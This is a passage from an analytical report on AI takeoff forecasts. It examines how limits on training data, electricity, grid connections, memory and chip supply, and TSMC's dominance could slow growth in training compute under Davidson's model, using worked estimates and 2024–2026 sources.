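Damages and licence fees from lawsuits raise the price of text, but large companies can pay them, as the critic conceded. A court order to stop using certain text, or to delete models trained on it, would reduce the quantity. The scaling law suggests that even this would do limited harm at first. If Chinchilla's developers had had half as much text and used the same compute to train a model twice as large, the loss would have risen by 0.004. Having about 14% less compute would have had the same effect, and at the pace of Davidson's simple takeoff they would have made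 up the difference in under two months.

But the scaling law treats all tokens as interchangeable. A ban on using a random half of the web would matter little, while a ban on using medical records could keep AI out of much of medicine, however much other text remained. The critic's point about particular professions is stronger than the general point about quality, and it concerns something a token count cannot measure.

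### Algorithms that need less text

Better algorithms could ease the shortage by getting more out of each token. Only gains in what Ho and colleagues call effective data help a developer who has run out of text. The argument for optimism is that much of the measured algorithmic progress may be of this kind.

Villalobos and colleagues take up this argument, putting algorithmic progress at 0.4 OOMs a year, based on Ho's work, and the growth of training sets at 0.38. If all the progress went into getting more out of the same text, it would almost exactly replace the missing growth in data. If only half did, developers would fall short by about 0.18 OOMs every year, and after five years they would have an eighth of the effective text that the trend requires. They say nobody knows what share of the progress actually has this effect.

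The share matters a great deal over the length of Davidson's forecast. His AGI requirement of 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms would call for nearly two million trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, about 6,000 times the effective stock. If algorithmic progress only made text go further, at 0.4 OOMs a year it would close this gap in nine or ten years from 2020, well before his median date of 2043. At 0.2 OOMs a year it would take until about 2039, only four years before that date. If the rate were slightly lower still, text would become the binding constraint.

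There is good reason to expect a lower rate, because the measured progress includes gains from better text, which Forethought thinks may be a large share of it. The argument is circular to that extent, since the progress that is supposed to make up for scarce data consists partly of finding better data. Filtering also discards text, so it can use up the stock faster. Forethought adds that it is unclear how much less data language models need today to learn the same thing.

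The experiments with scarce text are better evidence that real data savings are possible, because they held the text fixed. Kim's fivefold gain, all of it in effective data, equals nearly two years of progress at 0.4 OOMs a year. People also show that a learner can manage with far less text than any current model uses, but a forecaster can't infer from this when engineers will find out how.

This answer holds best for skills that people have already written about at length, such as general knowledge, ordinary prose and common programming, because a tenfold improvement in learning from examples does not help with a skill that has no examples. Ho's estimate comes from predicting encyclopaedia and newspaper text, so it gives no direct evidence about anything else.

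### Data made with compute

The other answer is that AI systems can produce their own training data, and they can generate enough text to do so. Villalobos and colleagues report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model's own text mostly repeats what the model has already learned, including its mistakes.

A model can improve by training on its own output when there is a reliable way to check that output. If a model writes a hundred solutions to a problem and a program keeps the three that are correct, those three are better than the model's average work, and training on them improves the model. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules determining who had won. AlphaGeometry learned to prove theorems from artificial problems alone. A similar method works for programming when tests can check whether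 the code runs correctly.

For skills like these, data really is a product of compute, and Davidson's rule survives with an extra cost. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, a third of what it takes to train on one. If the check accepts a share s of the output, the total for each useful token is:

operations per useful token = 6N + 2N/s

When s is one quarter, this comes to 14N, or 2.3 times the usual training compute. That is a one-time loss of 0.4 OOMs and leaves the later growth rate unchanged. When only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the penalty is a factor of 34, or 1.5 OOMs. If the success rate kept falling as the problems got harder, the penalty would keep growing and progress would slow. The formula also rests on the generous assumption that an accepted token is worth as much as a token of human text. Forethought notes that models often learn less from synthetic text than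 from human text, and that purely synthetic datasets often work less well than mixtures that keep some human writing.

Many valuable skills are hard to evaluate. It takes years to find out whether a research programme was a good idea, and even then the outcome may have been luck. A model can grade another model's essays, but training on those grades rewards whatever the grader scores highly, even if the writing is no better. Forethought describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited, so developers may need to build separate training environments for most parts of a job. People will have to do some of the work of designing these environments until models are good at it.

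Existing data also doesn't show some skills at all, a problem Forethought calls coverage. For example, the web has plenty of finished financial models but very few records of an analyst building one. Forethought argues that developers could collect such records quickly once AI learns as efficiently as people do. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Collection would take much longer with today's methods, which may need millions of examples for each job. Firms may also refuse to share their records, which often give them an advantage over competitors.

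The two answers cover different skills:

| Skills | Better algorithms applied to existing records | Data made with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming, games | Works well, since there is a large written record | Works well, since a program can check the result |
| General knowledge and prose | Works well | Works partly: models can rephrase and combine facts, but new facts must come from outside |
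| Research judgement, management | Works poorly, since records show results and seldom the reasoning | Works poorly, since feedback is slow and ambiguous |
| Physical trades, procedures inside firms | Works only after someone makes or releases the records | Works only where a simulation closely resembles the job |

This pattern affects how long takeoff lasts more than when it starts. AI could reach Davidson's 20% threshold largely through skills in the first two rows, but takeoff cannot finish without the others. If more compute brings fast progress in programming and slow progress in management, takeoff starts about when his model predicts but ends later. How much later depends on how long people take to record the remaining work and agree to share it. If Forethought is right about future algorithms, the delay could be months, but if methods still need as many examples as today's, it could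 be many years.

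## Energy as a cost and as a limit

Electricity, unlike data, is part of the price of a computing operation, though currently a small part. It can still limit a training run, because new power stations and grid connections take years to build, however much a developer is willing to pay.

### The electricity bill of a large training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about twelve times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour (kWh), and a chip rents for $2 an hour.

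- Chip time: 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^12 seconds, or 347 million hours
- Electricity: 347 million hours × 1.4 kW = about 490 million kWh, or 490 GWh
- Cost of electricity: 490 million kWh × $0.06 = $29 million
- Cost of chip time: 347 million hours × $2 = about $700 million

Electricity therefore costs about 4% as much as the chip time. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 145,000 chips and 200 MW of power, roughly what 170,000 American households use on average.

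These assumptions are close to the figures in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which works out at 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, or about 40% of its rated speed. An H100 with all its supporting equipment draws up to 1.7 kW, so 1.4 kW is a plausible average. The price of 6 cents is a little low, since Epoch AI puts the usual price for data centres at 8.7 cents. With 1.7 kW and 8.7 cents, the electricity bill rises to $51 million, or 7% of the cost of the chip time. Electricity's share depends just as much on the rental price, and would double if chips rented for $1 an hour.

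Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated training costs more carefully for 41 leading models released up to the end of 2023. They counted the value that the hardware lost during each training run, plus the electricity. On average, energy made up 9% of the total, AI chips 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and the network between servers 17%. Their 9% is consistent with the 4% in the example, because they found that renting the same chips costs about twice as much on average as owning them. For four of the models, they also included experiments and research staff pay, which lowered energy's share to between 2% and 6%.

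Energy's share of the cost is probably rising. According to Epoch AI, operations per dollar of chip double about every two years, while operations per unit of energy take three years to double. Over six years, the chip cost of an operation falls eightfold and its energy cost only fourfold, so the 4% in the example would become about 8%.

Even at 8%, a doubling of the price of electricity would delay a takeoff forecast by less than a month.

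### A forecast of the limits, made in 2024

Cottier and colleagues warn that a small share of cost does not rule out trouble in getting enough power. Epoch AI's 2024 study looked at this directly. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest run of 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The study estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow by then:

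| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, if the run uses several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency, the minimum time each training step takes | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. A single campus with 1 to 5 GW of power could support a run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

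Epoch AI estimated the power requirement by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW for training. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW.

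To estimate supply, Epoch AI started from about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would have 8 GW. That is more than the required 6 GW, but Epoch AI's uncertainty range runs from 2 to 45 GW. At the low end, the largest run would be a tenth of the size the trend implies.

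### What developers have built since

The largest sites have grown faster than this forecast required. The forecast has the power for a training run rising from 27 MW in mid-2024 to 6 GW in 2030, or about 2.4-fold a year, reaching roughly 190 MW by September 2026. By then, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that these six can draw 618 MW. A campus may not devote all its power to one training run, but a 190 MW run would need less than a third of that capacity.

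The total capacity of AI data centres has also grown quickly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses satellite images to track 93 data centres purpose-built for AI. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* gives their combined capacity as 17 GW in September 2026, a tenfold rise in 24 months, and about 50 GW once construction is complete. These figures are estimates of how much power the sites could draw, not measured use. Epoch AI's 2024 projection starts from 3 GW of American AI capacity at the end of 2023 and reaches just under 9 GW by September 2026. If half of the 17 GW is in the United States, those sites nearly match the projection without counting any smaller ones.

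Projections of what the largest site will need have also risen. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes an April 2025 forecast by Epoch AI that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. At 6 cents a kWh, a year of electricity for that machine would cost less than $5 billion. Anyone who could afford the chips could easily pay that bill, but Epoch AI expected developers to find the 9 GW harder to get than the chips or the money.

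The IEA's own projections are more restrained. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the agency published in April 2026, projects that electricity use by all data centres will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, notes that the agency's figure a year earlier was 945 TWh, so the intervening year's boom barely changed it. By November the agency had raised it to 1,000 TWh. The agency expects shortages of grid connections, power equipment and chip components to restrain growth despite booming investment.

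Within that total, the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year, compared with 50% in 2025. If chips also continue to become 1.28 times as efficient each year, the trend Epoch AI found for 2010 to 2024, the world's AI computing can grow about 1.6-fold a year, or 0.2 OOMs. That is a third of the rate at which the largest training runs have been growing. The largest run can grow faster than total AI computing only by taking a bigger share of it, lasting longer or using less precise arithmetic.

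The effect on takeoff is smaller than this difference suggests. Davidson's simple calculation already allows for the largest run's growing share of the world's chips. With 0.2 OOMs a year from electricity and efficiency, and 0.13 from software, the rest of the gap would take about nine years to cross instead of eight. This assumes that electricity for AI keeps growing by 25% a year until takeoff ends, which could be long after 2030. The IEA's figures are a forecast of what data centres will use, and a government or company in a greater hurry might get more electricity.

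### Waiting for a connection

A developer that needs 200 MW usually has to request it from a grid operator, which must check that its lines and power stations can handle the load and often has to build more. Epoch AI found in 2024 that transmission lines take about ten years to complete, that new power plants in the United States had recently waited five years on average to connect, and that large transformers could take two years to arrive. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) cites an IEA count of more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers waiting for connections worldwide.

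In Texas, more than 1,800 projects had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to connect a total of 474 GW by August 2026, about 90% of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) compares this total with the grid's record demand of 91 GW, set on 22 July.

The queue is a poor forecast of demand because much of it is speculative. Developers can apply in several places for a data centre they will build only once, if at all. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 66 GW of requests in its top tier and 128 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302 GW from its first planning study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. But the top tier alone is nearly three quarters of the record peak, so there would be a shortage even without the doubtful projects.

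On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT suspended the planning study the same day and stopped approving power for data centres of 75 MW or more. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centres might face delays. Abbott also halted environmental permits in September. State officials resumed issuing them on 16 November, but at the end of that month there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) gives 10 December as ERCOT's target for finishing the audit. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January. New York had already imposed a year-long halt in July.

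A pause of this kind can matter far more than a price rise. Suppose a developer's next run depends entirely on one Texas site and the pause delays it by four months. At the 0.5 OOMs a year in Davidson's simple calculation, the developer loses 0.17 OOMs of growth. Electricity would have to become about twelve times as expensive to have the same effect on the example run. Large developers have sites elsewhere, so the actual loss is probably much smaller.

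### Paying a premium for power

The main counterargument is that developers can avoid the queue by paying more, usually to build a gas-fired power station next to the data centre. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant takes less than two years to build and costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. An H100 costs about $30,000, or $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needs. If developers had to pay to build and run all the new plants, their hardware costs would rise by about 20%. By 2030 the increase would be 40%, because chips are becoming cheaper faster than they are becoming more efficient. In a takeoff forecast, a 20% increase is equivalent to a delay of about two months, and a 40% increase to about three and a half months.

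On-site power needs spare capacity because there is no grid to draw on when a turbine fails or demand jumps. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. For the 200 MW example, that means 260 to 340 MW, which would cost $240 million to $310 million at Epoch AI's lower price, compared with $4.3 billion for the chips. Leaving 145,000 chips idle would waste about $7 million a day at $2 per chip per hour, so the plant would pay for itself if it saved the developer five to seven weeks of waiting.

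Many developers have evidently decided to generate their own power. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts American data-centre projects with their own power at about 180 GW, including those still in planning. Kern finds that the Texas projects under construction tend to have their own power and a committed customer. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), Texas's pause on data-centre grid connections may not apply to data centres that generate all their own power and stay off the grid.

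However, the rush has created a new shortage, of gas turbines. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers cannot keep up. Some developers have installed jet engines instead, but those are running short too. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster than a grid connection for large numbers of data centres, and expects only 15 to 27 GW of it by 2030, mostly in the United States. If one developer could use a quarter of that for a single training run, roughly the share Epoch AI assumed for AI capacity in general, it would have 4 to 7 GW, compared with the 6 GW the trend requires. On-site gas could therefore supply most of the power the largest run needs, but only if one company secures an unusually large share of the turbines.

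Another, cheaper option is for data centres to be flexible about when they draw power from the grid. Grids have to be large enough for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to switch off or run on batteries in those hours can connect before anyone builds new lines. Texas already requires new large users to accept disconnection in an emergency. If the example cluster stood idle for 100 hours a year, an invented figure, it would lose about 1% of its computing time. The lost time would cost $29 million in chip rental, which is as much as the electricity for the whole training run but no more than the loss from waiting about four days for a connection. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. They need some batteries anyway, because the demand from AI servers can swing by more than half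 of their rated capacity within a second.

Developers can also split a training run between sites. Each site processes part of a batch of training text, and the sites exchange their results before the next batch begins. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km fibre-optic loop linking data centres across the United States. Signals would need about 0.11 seconds for each exchange, which allows about 240 million exchanges in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The volume of data sets a tighter limit. With a single network switch at each site, an exchange would take about five seconds for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. More switches and fibre would raise this limit to between 3 × 10^29 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and would cost little compared with the chips.

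Splitting a training run across many regions lets a developer combine their spare power, but it does not add to the national total. A developer can also free power at its best site by moving other work elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's electricity, and the work of serving users is easy to spread across many sites.

The shortage is also largely American. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI centres and found that people there regarded power supply as a solved problem (Fortune, 2025). One visitor's impression is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the limits of the American grid apply worldwide.

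### What FLOP per dollar records and what it misses

How much of this would show up in a trend in FLOP per dollar depends on how the forecaster measures cost. A full count would include electricity, the power plant and the time chips sit idle. The series behind Davidson's best guess covers only the price and performance of chips.

| Change | Full record of costs | Record of chip prices |
|---|---|---|
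| Electricity doubles in price | FLOP per dollar falls by about 4% | No effect |
| Chips use less energy per operation | FLOP per dollar rises slightly | No effect |
| Developers build their own gas plants | FLOP per dollar falls by up to about 17% | No effect |
| Chips wait for a connection | FLOP per dollar falls because the chips lose value unused | No effect |
| A government stops new connections | No effect on chips already running | No effect |

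The cost in the fourth row can be large. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, a chip that waits a year for power loses about 28% of its value before it is used.

Electricity prices are not a reliable warning of a shortage either. Tom's Hardware quotes the IEA's finding that there is no clear relationship yet between data-centre growth and rising electricity prices. Regulated grids mostly ration new connections by making applicants wait, so the wait can grow by years while the price per kWh stays the same.

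A power shortage could make the trend in chip prices look better. If developers don't have enough power to run new chips, they order fewer, and manufacturers may have to cut prices. FLOP per dollar would then rise faster while the largest training run stopped growing. Rental prices would be a better signal of the shortage, because chips that already have power would become scarcer and more expensive to rent.

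If the electricity supply and the length of training runs stayed fixed, training compute would grow by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year as chips became more energy-efficient, however cheap the chips were.

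## Semiconductors and silicon as costs and as limits

Developers spend far more on chips than on the electricity to run them, so the price of chips has a larger effect on FLOP per dollar. Most of that price is the seller's margin. Most of the rest pays for memory and for manufacturing that only a few companies can do, and hardly any pays for silicon.

### What an AI chip costs to make

Nvidia's B200 does its arithmetic on two processor dies, each a piece of silicon of about 800 mm². High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the dies and supplies data fast enough to keep them in use. TSMC joins the dies and the memory in an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the margin at about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000.

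| Part | Cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 9% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Two processor dies | about $870 | 3% |
| Faulty packages, circuit board, power supply, testing | about $1,530 | 5% |
| Seller's margin | about $25,600 | 80% |

The cost of the dies follows from Epoch AI's assumptions. TSMC builds the circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and a finished wafer costs about $17,000. Each wafer has room for about 65 dies of this size, and about 60% of them work, which leaves 39 good dies at about $440 each.

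The blank wafer is a small part of the $17,000. If it cost $500, an invented figure set deliberately high, the silicon in the two dies would cost $26. Even if the memory contained three times as much silicon as the dies, the total would be about $100, or 0.3% of the chip's price. Doubling the price of silicon would lengthen Davidson's simple takeoff by about a day.

Doubling the cost of the other parts would also delay takeoff only slightly, as long as Nvidia raised its price by only the extra cost. The delay would be about a month for memory and about ten days each for packaging and dies. These parts matter mainly because few factories can make them. A developer who offers twice as much for memory can take it from another buyer, but the factories can't produce much more of it that year.

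The margin has to cover Nvidia's research and software, so only part of it is profit. Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, where its margin is probably lower.

### Design, manufacturing and margins

Improvements in FLOP per dollar can come from three places:

FLOP per dollar = operations per transistor × transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost × (1 − margin)

Better design raises the first factor, and better manufacturing raises the second. For decades, much of the improvement came from manufacturing. Factories kept fitting more transistors on a chip that cost about the same to make, a pattern known as Moore's law. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), the cost per transistor followed Moore's law from 2004 to 2012 and then levelled off. The chart behind this claim runs only to about 2016, so it provides little evidence about the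 newest processes.

The review describes specialised hardware as the only known way to keep raising performance per dollar and per watt. Davidson's figure of 28% a year for graphics chips covers 2006 to 2022, which includes years when transistors were still getting cheaper. Projecting that rate forward assumes that better design alone can now match the gains that design and manufacturing once produced together. This may get harder as designers run out of general-purpose circuitry to remove.

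Memory has improved more slowly. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review finds that its cost per bit has fallen only modestly. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs across AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share for processor dies stayed at 13–14%. As with electricity, memory's growing share slows the improvement in FLOP per dollar.

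Chip makers' margins can change FLOP per dollar even when the technology stays the same. If Nvidia's margin fell from 80% to 50%, a B200 would cost $12,800 and FLOP per dollar would rise 2.5-fold, which is 0.4 OOMs, or nearly ten months of growth in the simple takeoff. If the margin rose to 90%, FLOP per dollar would halve.

When demand for chips exceeds capacity, sellers' margins usually rise, which pushes up prices. Davidson deliberately excludes these price rises by holding the price of a chip constant and counting chips. This is reasonable if the model's chip count is accurate. The events of 2026 test how quickly chip supply grows when spending rises.

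### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers. As AI companies bought more HBM, manufacturers moved wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* (2026). That left less memory for servers, personal computers and phones.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier. The industry shipped only about 4% more bits, so the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

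HBM prices reacted later because suppliers set them once a year, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains. The B200 estimate puts HBM at about $15 a gigabyte, or $1.90 a gigabit, while the $48 DDR5 chip costs $3 a gigabit. Manufacturers could therefore earn more per gigabit from ordinary memory, which is also easier to make. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that HBM4, the newest generation, will cost $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027.

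At those prices, the 192 GB in a B200 would cost $4,600 to $8,400. If Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip's price would rise by 5% to 17%, delaying the simple takeoff by two to seven weeks. If it kept its 80% margin, the price would rise by 27% to 87% and the delay would be two and a half to six and a half months, so Nvidia's pricing matters more than the price of the memory.

Servers also need ordinary DRAM and flash storage. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that these would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. It forecast that their share would rise to 68% in 2027, as total capital spending grew by 50%. On those figures, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%, and growth in AI budgets would be a very poor guide to growth in compute.

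### How long the shortage might last

The manufacturers expect the shortage to last for years. Samsung said in July that it would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would continue through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). The head of SK hynix, Nvidia's Korean supplier, called 2027 the "worst year" (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October, SK hynix (2026) forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030, because advanced memory is hard to make and new factories take a long time to build.

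SK Hynix said on its earnings call that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply and that its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out until 2029 (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*). The American manufacturer Micron has committed more than 75% of its output for fiscal 2027.

These companies benefit when customers expect a shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter. The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts, though they mostly show what buyers expected when they signed. Investors are less convinced. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak amid fears that AI spending would slow.

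By late November, TrendForce also disagreed with the manufacturers. Its main forecast, reported in UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026), is that ordinary DRAM prices will level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. In its pessimistic case, they start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027. TrendForce expects this partly because of new supply, and partly because limits on electricity and stricter data-centre policy will reduce demand. If it is right, memory will become plentiful partly because developers lack places to use it, and cheaper memory will do little to speed up training.

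Chip designers can also equip more chips from the same memory supply by putting less memory in each one. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that Nvidia was considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12 for a future chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply could equip up to 50% more chips. The ratio of memory to processors is therefore not strictly fixed. But even if every chip kept its full speed, the gain would be only 0.18 OOMs, about four months of growth, and designers could not repeat it many times. Less memory would probably slow each chip on some work.

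### Taking a larger share of existing factories

AI can grow for a while without new chip factories by taking chip-making capacity from other products. Davidson's model represents this as a rise in the share of the world's computing capacity used by the largest training run. That rise accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude in the simple takeoff.

The model treats computing capacity as a single pool, but an AI chip needs several inputs, and the room to expand differs greatly between them. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025:

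| Input | Share used for AI chips | Possible growth from taking the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | about 12% | 8-fold (0.9 OOMs) |
| High-bandwidth memory | over 90% | less than 1.1-fold |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | less than 1.1-fold |

Factories made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced processor wafers for the year's chips. At 39 good dies per wafer and two dies per B200, that is enough for about 65 million B200s. The year's high-bandwidth memory was worth about $31.6 billion, which at $15 a gigabyte and 192 gigabytes per B200 is enough for only about 11 million. Because memory was the tighter limit, AI chip output would not have risen even if phone makers had given up all their advanced processors.

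HBM production can grow more than the table suggests, because manufacturers can convert ordinary DRAM production to HBM. HBM made up roughly a quarter of DRAM revenue in 2025. If its share of capacity is similar, converting all DRAM production would allow about four times as much HBM, a gain of 0.6 OOMs. The practical limit is lower because AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. This conversion is well under way and is affecting other buyers. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%.

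Packaging capacity has grown much faster than Davidson's 22% a year. Monthly CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. A shortage at one step can therefore end within a couple of years if suppliers can add equipment quickly, although memory and processor factories take longer.

### New factories and output in 2030

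A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) describes a $13 billion SK hynix plant that will not start operating until 2030. Even a completed factory may add less memory than buyers expect, because HBM requires more manufacturing resources than ordinary DRAM.

SK hynix clearly has the money to expand faster. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, less than 40% of its revenue in the third quarter alone. It also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from a one-off investment gain. One possible explanation for the slower expansion is construction time, and another is that memory manufacturers have been through many gluts and don't want to cause the next one. Customers could overcome that caution by guaranteeing future purchases,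 but they can't do much about construction time.

In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that chip production could support a training run of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030. The wide range reflects how hard it is to predict chip output several years ahead. At the speed Meta's H100s reached with Llama 3.1, a 300-day run of that size would need roughly 10 million to 500 million H100s.

Memory supply gives a rougher but more recent estimate. SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25% in 2027, which happens to match Davidson's rate of 22% compounded continuously. If HBM output grew by about 25% a year from 2025, the 2030 supply would be enough for about 33 million B200s. At 40% a year, the rate SK hynix forecasts for spending on AI data centres, it would be enough for about 59 million.

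Epoch AI expects the leading supercomputer in 2030 to have two million chips, only 6% of the lower supply figure. But memory per chip keeps rising, and a B200 already has 2.4 times as much as an H100. If chips in 2030 had five times as much memory as a B200, the lower supply would be enough for fewer than 7 million of them, and that one supercomputer would use about 30% of a year's output.

Slow factory construction would matter most in a short takeoff. Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years, so a chip factory begun at the start might not open until the takeoff is ending. The chip supply during takeoff would therefore depend largely on earlier decisions, including those made during the wake-up period.

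Even so, a pause in factory expansion would have a limited effect. In Davidson's simple calculation, once the largest run's share stops rising, growth continues at 0.4 OOMs a year, and only about 0.1 of that comes from growth in the number of chips. If chip output stayed flat for three years, the loss would be about 0.3 OOMs, or nine months of growth, assuming that factories keep replacing old chips with better ones.

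### Losing TSMC

The 2023 review that warned of polluted training text also argued that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could stop this replacement. TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and an invasion might destroy its factories or scatter the people who know how to run them. Davidson's model assumes that the best chips stay available once they become available. The critic estimated the setback at about 20 months, the time rivals would need to reach TSMC's current technology.

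The critic cited an April 2023 survey in which international relations experts gave an average 24% chance of an attack within a year. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a full-scale invasion a 30% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. One reader agreed about the danger but said the United States was building comparable factories, so the risk would matter mainly over the next five years.

Nearly three of those five years have passed. The attack the survey asked about did not happen in the year it covered, but the dependence has hardly changed. Epoch AI still puts TSMC's share of advanced production at about 90%. The American share of all chip manufacturing fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review expects the supply chain to remain fragile despite the subsidies Congress approved in 2022. AI chips also depend on TSMC for packaging, so a rival's processor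 factory could not replace TSMC on its own.

The interruption would probably last longer than 20 months. That figure is only how far rivals trail in technology, and a rival that caught up would still have to build enough factories to replace 90% of the world's output. But a 20-month interruption would delay takeoff by less than 20 months, because existing chips would keep working and researchers could still improve software.

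In the simple calculation, more and better chips supply about 0.27 of the 0.4 OOMs a year. If no new chips arrived for 20 months, the loss would be 0.45 OOMs, a delay of a little over a year. After five years without new chips, the delay would be more than three years. Both delays would be longer if many chips wore out or if a lack of computing power slowed software research.

### How much better chips can get

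Even with plenty of factories, FLOP per dollar cannot improve forever. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, measures the remaining room for improvement in operations per joule. It adopts Epoch AI's estimate that the current kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, a little over 2 orders of magnitude.

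A different kind of chip could go further, up to a limit set by physics. Landauer's limit says that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a joule can pay for at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, which erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps bring the total to about 10:

3 × 10^20 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

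Today's chips reach about 10^13, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit. Forethought rounds this gap to 6. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed the limit.

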